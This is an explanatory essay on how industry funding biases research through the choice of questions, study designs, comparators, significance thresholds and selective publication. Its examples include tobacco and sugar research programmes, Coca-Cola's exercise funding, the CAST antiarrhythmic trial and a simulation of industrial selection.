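# Bias from the choice of questions and designs in industry-funded research, from drug trials to AI safety

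## How funding can bias research when the data are sound

Companies pay for much of the research on their own products. Drug makers run clinical trials, food companies sponsor nutrition studies, and social media and artificial intelligence (AI) companies publish work on the effects of the systems they sell. For more than thirty years researchers have studied whether the source of funding affects results, and in several fields they have found a *funding effect*, a statistical association between who pays for a study and whether its result favours the payer. Fraud explains some notorious cases, but a funder can also bias a body of research without anyone falsifying data, by influencing which questions researchers ask and how they design their studies.

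Suppose a company sells a sleeping pill, and ten questions about the pill are worth asking. Seven have answers the company would welcome, such as that people fall asleep faster, shift workers benefit, and the pill doesn't upset the stomach. The other three answers are unwelcome: old people who take the pill fall more often, many users find it hard to stop, and a cheap older pill works just as well. The company pays for seven studies, one for each welcome question, and competent researchers carry them out and report them accurately. A doctor who looks up the pill and counts papers will find seven in its favour and none against, and rechecking those seven won't reveal the falls. The company doesn't need to know the unwelcome answers in advance to end up with this selection. It may only suspect them, or its marketing department may simply have no use for a study of falls.

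### The choices between a question and a published paper

A sponsor can affect what readers learn as early as the choice of research question. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Lisa Bero, who studies research bias at the University of Colorado, said that studies with food-industry funding were more likely to look at single nutrients than at whole diets. A company can add a nutrient to a product, but it doesn't profit directly from a dietary pattern. It is less clear how far industry ties shift the research agenda of universities as a whole. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that earlier investigators disagreed about this, and that many relied on surveys and interviews with researchers, who may not notice the influence.

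A company can also bias research by choosing which researchers to fund. A sleep laboratory that records brain waves overnight will learn whether a sleeping pill helps people fall asleep, while an epidemiologist who works through hospital records will learn whether it leads to broken hips. By funding the laboratory, the company gets the kind of study it wants without asking anyone to change their methods. Philosophers of science call this industrial selection.

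*Design bias* is a tilt in results that comes from how researchers set up a study, even when they report the data accurately. The choice of subjects can cause it, because healthy thirty-year-olds may tolerate a pill that makes eighty-year-olds unsteady. Researchers can also introduce it through their choice of *comparator*, which is the treatment, product or model they compare with the one under study. A new sleeping pill will look better beside a dummy pill than beside a good older drug at its proper dose. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials used one of the easier or safer comparisons: a placebo, another drug from the same company, or the same drug at a different dose.

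An *endpoint* is the outcome that a study measures. A *surrogate endpoint* stands in for the outcome that matters. For example, a trial of a sleeping pill might measure how many minutes people take to fall asleep instead of how well they cope the next day. When the endpoint is measured can also affect a study's conclusion. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Twitter (now X) of the notes that users write to correct misleading posts. The company's researchers found a meaningful drop in engagement after a note appeared, but most of the sharing had already happened by then. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that the researchers would have reached a very different conclusion if they had counted sharing both before and after the note. The length of a study matters as well, because a two-week trial of the sleeping pill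 can't reveal a dependence that takes six months to develop.

Fries and Krishnan (2004), in *Equipoise, design bias, and randomized controlled trials*, looked at 45 industry-sponsored trials presented at a single rheumatology meeting and found that all 45 favoured the sponsor's drug. Fries, who had often helped plan such trials, wrote with Krishnan that company staff and consultants use everything they know about a drug to choose the patients, doses, duration, endpoints and comparators that are likely to give a positive result. They did not think this was necessarily bad. Companies drop weak drugs before they reach expensive trials, so a high success rate is partly a sign that the earlier screening worked, and fewer patients end up taking something useless. Of the 45 trials, 32 had a placebo arm, which earlier evidence probably suggested the drug would beat. *Ethics of randomised controlled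 trials* (2004), a reply in the same journal, makes what seems the more important point, that the outcomes that interest a sponsor often differ from those that interest patients and their doctors, so a trial can be an efficient use of the sponsor's money without answering the doctor's question.

Even if the sleeping pill does nothing, chance will make the people who take it sleep slightly better or worse than those who take a placebo. Researchers therefore calculate a *p-value*, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the pill had no effect. By convention, they call a result *statistically significant* when p is below 0.05, which will happen in about one in twenty trials of a pill that does nothing.

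If the researchers measure twenty independent outcomes and the pill affects none of them, the chance that at least one will look significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Testing many outcomes therefore requires a stricter threshold. The simplest correction divides the threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.0025 and brings the chance of any false alarm back to about 5 per cent, but it also makes a real effect easier to miss.

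A funder benefits from a lenient threshold for statistical significance when it hopes to find an effect, and from a strict one when it hopes not to. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found both in research involving Meta, Facebook's owner. A company study of benefits to well-being counted results with p below 0.1 as significant. A later collaboration with academics, on possible harms around an election, corrected for the number of outcomes. It found that people who left Facebook voted for Donald Trump somewhat less often, with a p-value of 0.015 before correction and 0.076 after. The researchers treated this result as not significant, though it would have counted as significant in the well-being study. This does not prove that anyone chose a threshold to get a particular answer, since different teams wrote the papers and a study with many outcomes should correct for them. But a reader told only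 which results were significant could not tell how much of the difference came from the rules used.

The company can also have sole control over the two remaining choices, who gets access to the data and what is published. For example, it may hold the complaints that users of the pill have phoned in and give researchers only a summary. *Selective publication* means publishing some completed studies and withholding others because of their results. The arithmetic for twenty outcomes also applies to twenty trials. If a company runs enough trials of a useless pill, one will probably show a benefit by chance, and if the company publishes only that one, the journals will contain an accurate report of a misleading result. Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, gives the example of antidepressant trials that companies submitted to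 regulators. Trials with positive results were much more likely to be published, sometimes more than once, so the published evidence for the drugs looked much stronger than the full evidence.

The usual remedy is *preregistration*, a public, dated record of a study's hypotheses and planned analysis, which researchers make before they see the data. It lets outsiders notice that a trial was never published or that its main endpoint changed. But researchers often depart from their plans without disclosing it, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out, and a social media company can try out several designs in private and register only the one that works. Preregistration also doesn't correct bias in the choice of question, so the seven sleeping-pill studies could all have had impeccable public plans and still addressed the same questions.

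### Association, cause and dishonesty

Arguments about industry money often conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that funding is correlated with favourable results, that funding causes them, and that the researchers are dishonest.

Researchers can establish an association between funding and results by collecting similar studies, sorting them by funder and counting the results. *Combating the Funding Effect in Science* (Krimsky, 2010) traces this method to the early 1990s, some years after medical journals began to ask authors about their financial interests. It has since spread well beyond drug research. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses a survey of research on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 intervention studies funded entirely by industry had an unfavourable result, compared with seven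 of the 19 with mixed funding or no industry funding.

An association between industry funding and positive results can have an innocent explanation. Scientific American's *Industry-sponsored drug trials more likely to report positive results* covered an analysis in which 85 per cent of industry-funded trials had positive outcomes, compared with 50 per cent of government-funded ones. But the industry trials tended to come at later stages of testing, when researchers already know more about whether a drug works. Companies might also be good at choosing drugs that will succeed. Krimsky's *Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Bias Research?* (2012) cautions that people often attribute the funding effect to bias, sometimes without saying so.

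Showing that funding affects results requires comparing trials that differ in who paid for them and in as little else as possible. Nobody assigns sponsors to trials at random, but Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, came close by finding psychiatric trials in which different funders had tested the same drugs against each other. When trials compared the antidepressants Effexor and Prozac, Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 funded only by its maker, Wyeth, and in one of the three with other funding. Across all the antidepressant and antipsychotic trials, a drug looked 49 per cent more effective against the same comparators when its own manufacturer was involved.

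Most of the gap disappeared when Oostrom added unpublished trials to the data, which points to selective publication. Trial length, dose, number of patients and the patients' age and illness at the start were similar whoever paid. Fries and Krishnan blamed design and thought publication bias a minor factor, but both accounts can be right about different parts of the problem. Oostrom's method compares the same drugs with each other, so it excludes the effect of choosing a comparator, which is perhaps the most powerful design choice. Oostrom also found that companies test more effective drugs and select weaker comparators. The sponsorship effect was smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require preregistration, though other norms of openness were changing at the same time.

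Comparing studies by funder can't by itself show how the bias arose. Bero told the National Academies workshop that investigators look for the cause by comparing study plans with publications, reading internal company documents and interviewing researchers and funders. When she and her colleagues examined 19 company-sponsored trials of gabapentin, a drug that its maker tested for nerve pain, they found that seven had never been published. In some published papers, a new, statistically significant outcome had replaced the primary outcome named in the study plan.

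A charge of dishonesty needs evidence of what particular people knew and did, such as an admission or original records that contradict a report. Sismondo, who treats misconduct as separate from favourable design, cites litigation documents showing that company employees published conclusions about the antidepressant citalopram that the trial data could not support. *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* cites a 2002 survey of 3,247 National Institutes of Health scientists, 15.5 per cent of whom admitted changing a study's design, methods or results under pressure from a funding source. That figure is worrying but imprecise, because it groups agreeing to a different design with changing a result, which is a very different act. In the sleeping-pill example, the company's money makes the record lopsided even though every researcher is honest.

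### Why checking each paper is not enough

Reviewers of medical evidence use checklists to judge whether a trial is trustworthy. They check whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, whether patients and doctors were unaware of who was taking what (*blinding*), and whether many patients dropped out. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review of 75 papers on drug and device research, found that company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable efficacy results, but did no worse on such checks and did better on blinding. Its reviewers concluded that the standard tools could not explain the difference in results.

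Reviewers apply a checklist to one paper at a time, so they can't use it to find missing studies. A checklist can establish that a trial compared its patients fairly, but it doesn't cover whether doctors would have wanted a different comparison. Reviewers need a list of the trials that researchers started to detect selective publication, and a list of the questions that mattered to detect a skewed choice of questions. No registry provides the second list, because registries don't include studies that nobody proposed.

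Disclosure of funding is only a limited help. It lets readers sort studies by sponsor, which made research on funding effects possible, but it does not fill gaps in the record. In Krimsky's phrase, it replaces "secrecy of bias" with "openness of bias". A funding statement can also understate the sponsor's role. According to Sismondo, companies and their subcontractors design, organise, analyse and write up most company-sponsored drug trials, so a firm thanked for its support may have run the entire study.

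### Payment and dependence on access

Researchers who refuse all company money can still depend on the company. For example, those who study harmful posts on a social media platform need access to the posts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues explain that platforms typically let researchers collect data only if they agree to delete whatever the platform later removes. Privacy is a good reason for this rule, but the deletions mean that independent researchers lose the worst material and will underestimate how much of it there was. Platforms can also use the terms as a threat. X told some researchers to delete all the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. In AI research, independent researchers may depend on a company for the computing power to run a large experiment, or for permission to examine a model that only its developer can access.

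Dependence on a company's data is harder to study than dependence on its money. Comparing results by funder will not detect it, because researchers who relied on a company's data may truthfully declare that they had no company funding. It is also harder to remedy, because a public agency can replace a company's grant with public money, but no grant will buy data that the company refuses to release.

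## Tobacco and sugar: paying for questions about other causes

The sleeping-pill company in the earlier example funded research on questions about its own pill that were likely to have favorable answers. Cigarette makers, sugar producers and soft-drink companies have also funded research on things they don't sell, such as heredity, indoor air and exercise. The findings may be true and still help the sponsor, because most common diseases have several causes and the company can discuss each new one instead of its product.

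### The tobacco industry's research council

In the early 1950s, as evidence mounted that smoking caused lung cancer, American cigarette makers turned to the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (2024) reports that the firm's head, John Hill, convinced them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. In January 1954 the companies placed an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in 448 newspapers. They promised to support research into all aspects of smoking and health, and set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research, to award the grants.

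The companies chose the board of scientists that decided which proposals deserved funding, then cited the board as proof of independence. The original board included nobody known to believe that cigarettes caused disease. Some members received grants themselves. Industry lawyers also helped to select research projects. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) traces this practice through the internal papers of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson.

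The board's first chairman, Clarence Cook Little, testified in a 1960 court case that the committee had conducted no studies of tobacco smoke. He said that studying it would be a waste of time because nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer. He also refused to support animal experiments, which he thought relevant only to animals, and the committee sponsored no epidemiology, the study of disease in human populations. These choices ruled out the main ways the committee could have learned whether smoking was dangerous.

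In 1989 a survey asked the council's grantees whether their research had anything to do with understanding the relationship between smoking and health, and only about one in six said that it did. This figure doesn't show how the money was divided, and it relies on the scientists' own descriptions, but it is hard to reconcile with the promise in the advertisement. *What scientists funded by the tobacco industry believe about the hazards* (Cummings, Sciandra and colleagues, 1991) also reported what the grantees thought of cigarettes. According to Time's *Smoke Gets In Their Eyes*, 93 per cent strongly believed that smoking caused most lung-cancer deaths. The council, which was spending $18 million a year, never accepted that smoking caused cancer.

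The industry replied that it sponsored studies regardless of their results. That may well have been true of most of the grants, since a funder has little reason to worry about the results of studies that don't examine smoking.

In an internal document from 1970, Philip Morris's director of research said the industry was interested in "evidence which we believe denies the allegation that cigarette smoking causes disease". Notes from a 1978 meeting of company officials describe the council as valuable mainly for public relations. Some industry scientists had long accepted much of the case against cigarettes. Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed 78 papers in 1953 and concluded that the clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer.

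A 1972 memorandum by Fred Panzer, a vice-president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, gives the clearest account of how pointing to other causes could help the industry. Panzer wrote that for nearly twenty years its strategy had included "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He said this had worked in court and in politics, but that the public needed "credible alternatives" to smoking as the cause of disease. He offered the constitutional hypothesis, that smokers differ from non-smokers in ways that could explain their illnesses, and the multifactorial hypothesis, that many factors contribute to the diseases blamed on smoking.

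If the constitutional hypothesis were right, giving up cigarettes might do nothing to prevent cancer, but the multifactorial hypothesis could be entirely true without making cigarettes any safer. Suppose that a disease strikes 1 in 1,000 people, that smoking multiplies the risk by ten, and that a workplace dust doubles it. If the effects multiply, 20 in 1,000 smokers who breathe the dust will fall ill. Removing the dust would prevent 10 of those cases, and removing the cigarettes would prevent 18. These figures add up to more than 20 because some cases would be prevented by removing either exposure. Discovering the effect of the dust therefore doesn't show that smoking is less harmful. But a newspaper reader may assume that causes share a fixed amount of blame, and conclude that cigarettes matter less than they seemed to.

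When second-hand smoke became an issue, the companies funded research through another body, the Center for Indoor Air Research. Bero told the National Academies workshop that none of the center's peer-reviewed projects focused on second-hand smoke. They addressed subjects such as whether carpets gave off harmful fumes and whether an office plant improved the air, which Bero calls "distracting research". The center paid for work on second-hand smoke through a much smaller group of projects that were not peer reviewed, and that work appeared in court cases.

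The asthma research is a subtler example because the alternative causes were serious, and a doctor would want to know about them as well as about smoke. In the 1990s, Philip Morris cited studies that linked children's breathing problems to damp homes, infections, heredity and gas cooking. *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing* (2022) describes the center's asthma funding as a copy of this strategy, aimed at research on poor inner-city families.

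A 1998 legal settlement forced the companies to dissolve both the council and the center. A 2006 court verdict barred American tobacco companies from re-creating them, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* recounts.

### A sugar review and an unfinished rat experiment

The sugar industry had started earlier, forming the Sugar Research Foundation in 1943. In 1954 the tobacco committee hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, as its associate scientific director. Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt (2015), in *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, suggest he was well placed to pass on the sugar industry's methods, though his move doesn't show that he did.

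In the 1960s, nutrition researchers disagreed about how far sugar, rather than fat, was to blame for heart disease. The Sugar Research Foundation secretly paid for a review of the evidence, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 1967. Its authors, who included the Harvard nutritionist Mark Hegsted, discounted the studies that linked table sugar to heart disease. In a 2016 paper, Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz reported that the foundation had set the review's objective, supplied articles for it and received drafts.

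In *Science* in 2018, the historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer disputed the idea of a sugar conspiracy. They argued that industry funding was normal in nutrition research at the time, that journals did not expect authors to disclose it, and that the Harvard researchers had scientific reasons for blaming fat. This makes it much less likely that the money changed anyone's mind. But the foundation didn't need to change minds if it could pay people who already doubted the case against sugar to write the review that doctors would read. The customs of the time are a fair defence of the individual scientists, but if every food industry followed them, more of the literature had hidden sponsors.

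The foundation also funded research on a riskier question. In earlier experiments, rats that ate starch had lower cholesterol than rats that ate sucrose, and an antibacterial drug raised cholesterol only in the starch-fed rats, which suggested that gut bacteria were involved. *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia* (Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz, 2017) uses internal documents to reconstruct the foundation's attempt to test this. Under the name Project 259, the foundation gave W.F.R. Pover of the University of Birmingham in England $29,304 between June 1968 and September 1970.

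Pover used rats raised in isolators to keep them free of bacteria. In August 1970 he reported that those on a high-sugar diet had sharply lower triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, than rats on ordinary pellets, with no overlap between the groups. He planned next to expose the same rats to bacteria and feed them sugar again. He wrote that if their triglycerides then rose, he would have conclusive proof that bacteria played a role. He needed about 18 weeks, roughly three months more than the foundation had agreed to fund, but the foundation did not extend the grant. In September its vice-president of research, John Hickson, described the project's value to the industry as "nil". Kearns and her co-authors could find no published results.

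An earlier finding in the project was potentially more awkward for the sugar industry. Urine from rats on the ordinary diet contained more of a substance that inhibits beta-glucuronidase, an enzyme that other researchers had associated with bladder cancer. In October 1969 American regulators removed cyclamate, an artificial sweetener that competed with sugar, from their list of safe foods because rats on high doses had developed bladder tumours. The industry therefore had good reason to worry about even weak evidence linking sugar to cancer.

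Kearns and colleagues think the foundation probably expected that ending its funding would keep damaging results out of print. The timing fits, and in a 1974 report the foundation itself interpreted the experiment as showing that bacteria helped turn sucrose into blood fats. But they quote no document that gives this as the reason for stopping. Late equipment had already delayed the project, and Hickson made his assessment during a wider review of the foundation's research. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that Pover may have failed to find other funding in time, or finished the work and found it unpublishable.

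The cancer finding is weak evidence too. It concerned an enzyme rather than tumours, and the ordinary pellets contained soya, fish meal and yeast, so they differed from the sugar diet in much more than starch. Still, a sponsor that funds research in stages can look at early results before deciding whether to fund the rest. If it stops, someone who reads only the journals will never learn that it did.

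### Coca-Cola and exercise

In 2015 *The New York Times* reported that Coca-Cola was funding scientists who shifted the blame for obesity away from bad diets. The company had financial ties to the Global Energy Balance Network, a non-profit that presented itself as a campaign against obesity. After the criticism Coca-Cola promised to be more open about its research funding, and it published lists of what it had funded, which outsiders could count.

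Fabbri, Holland and Bero searched the websites of ten large food and drink companies for research projects with universities (*How food companies shape the nutrition research agenda*, 2018). Only Coca-Cola and a cocoa research centre belonging to Mars gave enough detail. The researchers traced 204 publications to 37 projects. Of these publications, 40.7 per cent dealt with physical activity and 10.8 per cent with highly processed food.

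Both percentages are shares of all 204 publications, not of projects, money or papers on obesity. A paper could fall under several topics. The total also combines papers linked to two companies with very different interests. Mars accounted for 24 papers, of which 23 concerned nutrients and only one physical activity. Of the other 180 papers, 82, or about 46 per cent, dealt with physical activity. That figure is uncertain because almost a third of the 204 papers named no funder, and the researchers had matched papers to projects by topic and lead scientist.

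A more serious limitation is that the study had no comparison group. To show that Coca-Cola favoured exercise unusually strongly, researchers would need to know how often scientists without company money study it. Fabbri and other colleagues had already compared topics by funder in 213 trials and 121 observational studies of nutrition and obesity. They found no statistically significant difference, but so few papers disclosed food-industry funding that they could easily have missed one. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites some support for the claim about Coca-Cola, from a study of health organisations that the company funded in Spain between 2010 and 2016. In that study, 70 per cent of the organisations' articles focused on inactivity rather than sugar as a cause of obesity.

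Only 47 of the 204 papers examined a product or ingredient that the sponsor sold. Of those, 33 reached a favourable conclusion, two an unfavourable one, and 12 were neutral or unclear. The usual test for a funding effect would use only these 47 and exclude the other 157, because a study of exercise can't reach a conclusion for or against a soft drink. But if the funding shifted attention from sugar to exercise, it did so through the excluded papers.

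### What topic counts and internal documents can prove

In *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, Fabbri, Lai and colleagues (2018) found 36 articles, across different fields, on sponsors' choice of research topics. The 19 that compared the topics of industry-funded and other research showed that companies tend to favour questions about products, processes or activities that can be sold.

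Comparing studies by funder can't show why a company chose its topics or what the researchers would have studied without the money. For example, a researcher who has studied exercise for twenty years may apply to Coca-Cola because nobody else is offering a grant.

Seven of the articles used internal industry documents, which can show what a company intended. These articles described how companies prioritized topics that supported their positions in policy debates and lawsuits. But such documents usually become public through litigation or leaks, so the evidence comes mostly from companies that got into trouble. An executive's plan to distract the public also doesn't prove that the public was distracted. In the remaining ten articles, which used surveys and interviews, researchers generally knew that sponsors could influence their priorities.

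The tobacco case is the strongest because documents, testimony and the grantees' own descriptions all agree. For sugar, the documents establish the payments more firmly than the motive for ending Project 259. The evidence on Coca-Cola's research consists mostly of counts without a comparison group. Other industries show similar patterns. Bero told the workshop that research funded by the gambling industry tends to emphasise the psychology and genes of addicts, much as tobacco companies promoted genetic explanations of cigarette addiction. *Alcohol industry involvement in science* (McCambridge and Mialon, 2018) reviewed 161 publications and found extensive concern about the industry's role and some opposing views, but few studies that tested either.

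### When a choice of topic misleads the public

Bero accepts that companies are free to fund research that suits their business. The questions may also be worth asking. *When researchers accept funding from the tobacco industry* reports that the Council for Tobacco Research boasted of having supported Baruj Benacerraf's Nobel-winning work in immunology. Exercise is good for people whether or not a soft-drink company pays to study it, and research on damp helps children with asthma. Without these sponsors, some of this research might never have happened.

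Critics of tobacco funding replied that even researchers who keep their independence can help the industry claim that the dangers of smoking are in doubt, as Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* reported in the 1990s. In 1985 R.J. Reynolds ran newspaper advertisements that publicized its support for independent research and described the controversy over smoking as still open. A grant for excellent immunology would serve this purpose whatever the researchers found, because the company was presenting the existence of research as evidence that nobody yet knew the answer.

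A funder's choice of topic does little damage if other funders pursue the neglected questions and readers judge each cause on its own evidence. It biases public belief when people judge a cause's importance by the amount of research on it, or take continuing research as a sign that a settled question is still open. An accurate paper on exercise can contribute to the first mistake if readers have seen twenty like it and hardly any on sugar.

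Public money doesn't always correct the imbalance. Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt describe how the US National Cancer Institute invited tobacco companies onto the planning committee when it set out to develop a less hazardous cigarette. The institute had practical reasons, since the companies knew the product and would have to make any new version. But research on a safer cigarette was also far more acceptable to the companies than a campaign to get people to stop smoking.

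In a Gallup poll in January 1954, the month of the "Frank Statement", 41 per cent of Americans said that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. In a 1970 study for R.J. Reynolds, 68 per cent of smokers still either agreed that moderate smoking was safe or said they didn't know. By 1999 the Gallup figure had risen to 92 per cent. Nobody can say how much of the earlier doubt came from the council's grants, because the companies were also advertising heavily and smokers had their own reasons to hope that smoking was safe.

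## Heart-rhythm drugs: funding the researchers whose methods favour the product

Tobacco and sugar companies funded research on topics that drew attention away from what they sold. When scientists disagree about how to test a product, the company that sells it can instead fund those whose methods make the product look good, a strategy called industrial selection. Philosophers of science often illustrate this with drugs that doctors gave to heart patients in the 1980s to suppress irregular heartbeats.

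### Extra heartbeats as a stand-in for death

Some people who survive a heart attack have early, extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. They may not notice these beats, but Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, cite evidence that patients with more than ten an hour had a fourfold higher death rate. Cardiologists hoped that suppressing the beats with drugs would prevent sudden deaths. They could easily check for suppression by having a patient wear a portable heart recorder before and after starting a drug.

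The count of extra beats was a risky surrogate endpoint. The beats might only be a sign of the damage that kills the patient, in which case removing them would do no good. The drug might also harm the heart in some other way. But Holman and Bruner (2017) point out in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that researchers needed only days or weeks to show that a drug suppressed the beats, while a study of survival took years and cost far more.

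Bernard Lown, the Harvard cardiologist who proposed in 1979 that suppressing the beats might save lives, warned that the drugs sometimes made irregular rhythms worse and thought that the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. His group treated only high-risk patients and used death as its main endpoint. Two other researchers, Joel Morganroth and R.A. Winkle, were more enthusiastic about the drugs and were building their reputations by measuring how well the drugs suppressed the beats.

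Drug companies looking for academic partners approached researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. The manufacturers organised a conference on how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, should evaluate heart-rhythm drugs, and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker called it "unreasonably expensive" to measure whether a drug prevented cardiac deaths. Another argued against using Lown's system for grading patients' risk in research. Researchers who disagreed attended but gave none of the talks on how to measure whether the drugs worked.

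Winkle later found that the drugs might have deadly side effects and began to test them more rigorously, and the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers whose views still suited the companies kept their funding and published many papers. They went on to write textbooks, organise symposia and sit on FDA advisory panels. Suppression gradually became the usual measure of success, even among researchers without company money.

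Holman and Bruner, who take much of this history from Thomas Moore's book *Deadly Medicines*, note that Morganroth recommended much the same methods in 1978, before he worked with industry, as in 1986. They don't accuse him of selling his opinions. The companies chose him for views he already held. Industrial selection can favour topics as well as methods. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, give the example of Wilhelm Hueper, whose sound research on asbestos and lung cancer the tobacco industry supported. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see a similar risk in social media research, where a few academics with company ties get data that their peers can't.

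### The trial that counted deaths

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing the extra beats kept people alive. An American government agency, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, sponsored it. Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, describes a plan to enrol 4,400 patients at 27 centres, starting in June 1987. The main endpoint was sudden cardiac death. All patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none.

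Before the comparison began, every patient took one or more of three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, to see whether any of them suppressed the extra beats. By the end of March 1989, a drug had done so in 1,727 of 2,309 patients. Only those 1,727 entered the comparison. The investigators randomly assigned them to continue with an active drug or switch to a placebo, without telling patients or doctors which. This made CAST an unusually direct test of the surrogate endpoint, because a drug had already suppressed the extra beats in every patient compared.

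The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide parts of the trial in April 1989, after patients had spent an average of ten months on their assigned treatment. Their *Preliminary report* (1989) gave these figures:

| Outcome | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia, or non-fatal cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5) |
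| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5) |

The relative risk is the rate among patients on the drugs divided by the rate among those on placebo. The confidence intervals are wide because there were few deaths, but even their lower ends indicate serious harm. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

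The trial continued with moricizine alone. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), the investigators changed the entry rules to find patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias, who might therefore have had more to gain. They stopped that part early too, in August 1991, because of excess deaths.

Doctors could easily have missed the danger in their own practice. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports that 90 per cent of patients on the drugs were still alive after a year, compared with 95 per cent on placebo. A doctor with twenty such patients on the drugs would repeatedly see the extra beats disappear from their recordings, but would see only about one additional death a year, among people already at risk of dying from heart disease.

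Manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide when the news broke (Maloney 1989, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*). If all of them had faced the same added risk as the trial patients, the drugs would have caused roughly 9,000 deaths in ten months. But many patients were taking the drugs for other rhythm problems, and nobody knew how their risk differed. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate of tens or even hundreds of thousands of deaths from antiarrhythmic drugs. The upper end of that range would require many years of use, or many more patients on equally dangerous drugs.

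### Simulating a field of honest scientists

Company money may have unconsciously influenced the researchers in this history, so Holman and Bruner built a computer simulation that ruled out such influence. They adapted a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, in which scientists try to find out which of two options works better and learn from one another's results.

In the version with company funding, twenty scientists compare giving patients a drug with giving them nothing. The true success rate is 50 per cent without the drug and 45 per cent with it. But each scientist judges success by a fixed method, which may make either option look better or worse than it is. A scientist who counts suppressed heartbeats, for example, might record success in 52 per cent of patients on the drug. The computer draws these apparent success rates at random around the true ones, and Holman and Bruner vary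 how widely they spread.

In each round, a scientist tests whichever option she currently thinks is better, running between 50 and 100 trials depending on how productive she is. She then updates her opinion using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with. She does this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

In each round, there is also a 2 per cent chance that a newcomer replaces one of the scientists. Newcomers start with random opinions but copy their method from someone already in the field. A scientist who runs twice as many trials as a colleague is twice as likely to be copied.

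Finally, the company funds every scientist whose method makes the drug appear to work more than 48 per cent of the time, which is more than three percentage points above its true rate. The money pays for extra trials, 20 a round in one set of simulations and 100 in another. It doesn't change the scientist's opinions or methods.

Even without the company, the field was less likely to settle on the better option when methods differed widely. Some scientists' methods made the drug look better than no treatment, and their results and trainees could prevail by chance. Company funding made the correct conclusion considerably less likely, and larger grants reduced the chance further. The extra trials gave the funded scientists more influence on their colleagues' opinions immediately, and more trainees later. When all the scientists used the same method, the funding had no such effect, because the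 company could not select scientists whose methods were more favourable to the drug.

Holman and Bruner then added a public funder to see whether it would correct the bias. Under a merit-based policy, it supported every scientist who ran more than 75 trials a round. For example, a scientist who can run 60 trials alone and 80 with the company's help qualifies for public money, while a colleague who runs 70 without a sponsor does not. The public funder ignores scientists' conclusions, but it pays disproportionately for methods the company has already chosen, which made the problem worse in the simulations.

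When the public funder ignored trials that the company had paid for, its grants made the field significantly more reliable. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that this would be hard in practice, because a real agency would need to know which work had industry funding and researchers' disclosures are seriously flawed. A committee might also find it strange to disregard good research because of who paid for it. But the merit-based policy has a parallel in the heart-drug case, since many of the researchers with industry funding also held grants from the National Institutes of Health.

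### How quickly a favoured method can spread

A simple illustrative calculation isolates the effect of newcomers copying productive scientists. Unlike Holman and Bruner's model, it leaves out evidence, opinions and chance.

Suppose that 30 of every 100 papers in a field use a method that favours the drug, and that company funding doubles the output of the scientists who use it. They then produce 60 papers while everyone else still produces 70, so their share rises from 30 per cent to 60/130, or 46 per cent. If newcomers adopt methods in proportion to the papers they see, the next generation starts at 46 per cent. Without anyone changing their mind, the same funding then raises the share to 63 per cent in that generation and 77 per cent in the one after.

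In general, if the favourable method accounts for a share p of output and funding raises the method's output by a fraction f, the next share is p(1+f)/(1+pf). This is the method's enlarged output divided by the field's total output, which has grown by pf. The funding multiplies the ratio of favourable papers to other papers by 1+f in every generation. Here the ratio goes from 3:7 to 6:7, 12:7 and 24:7.

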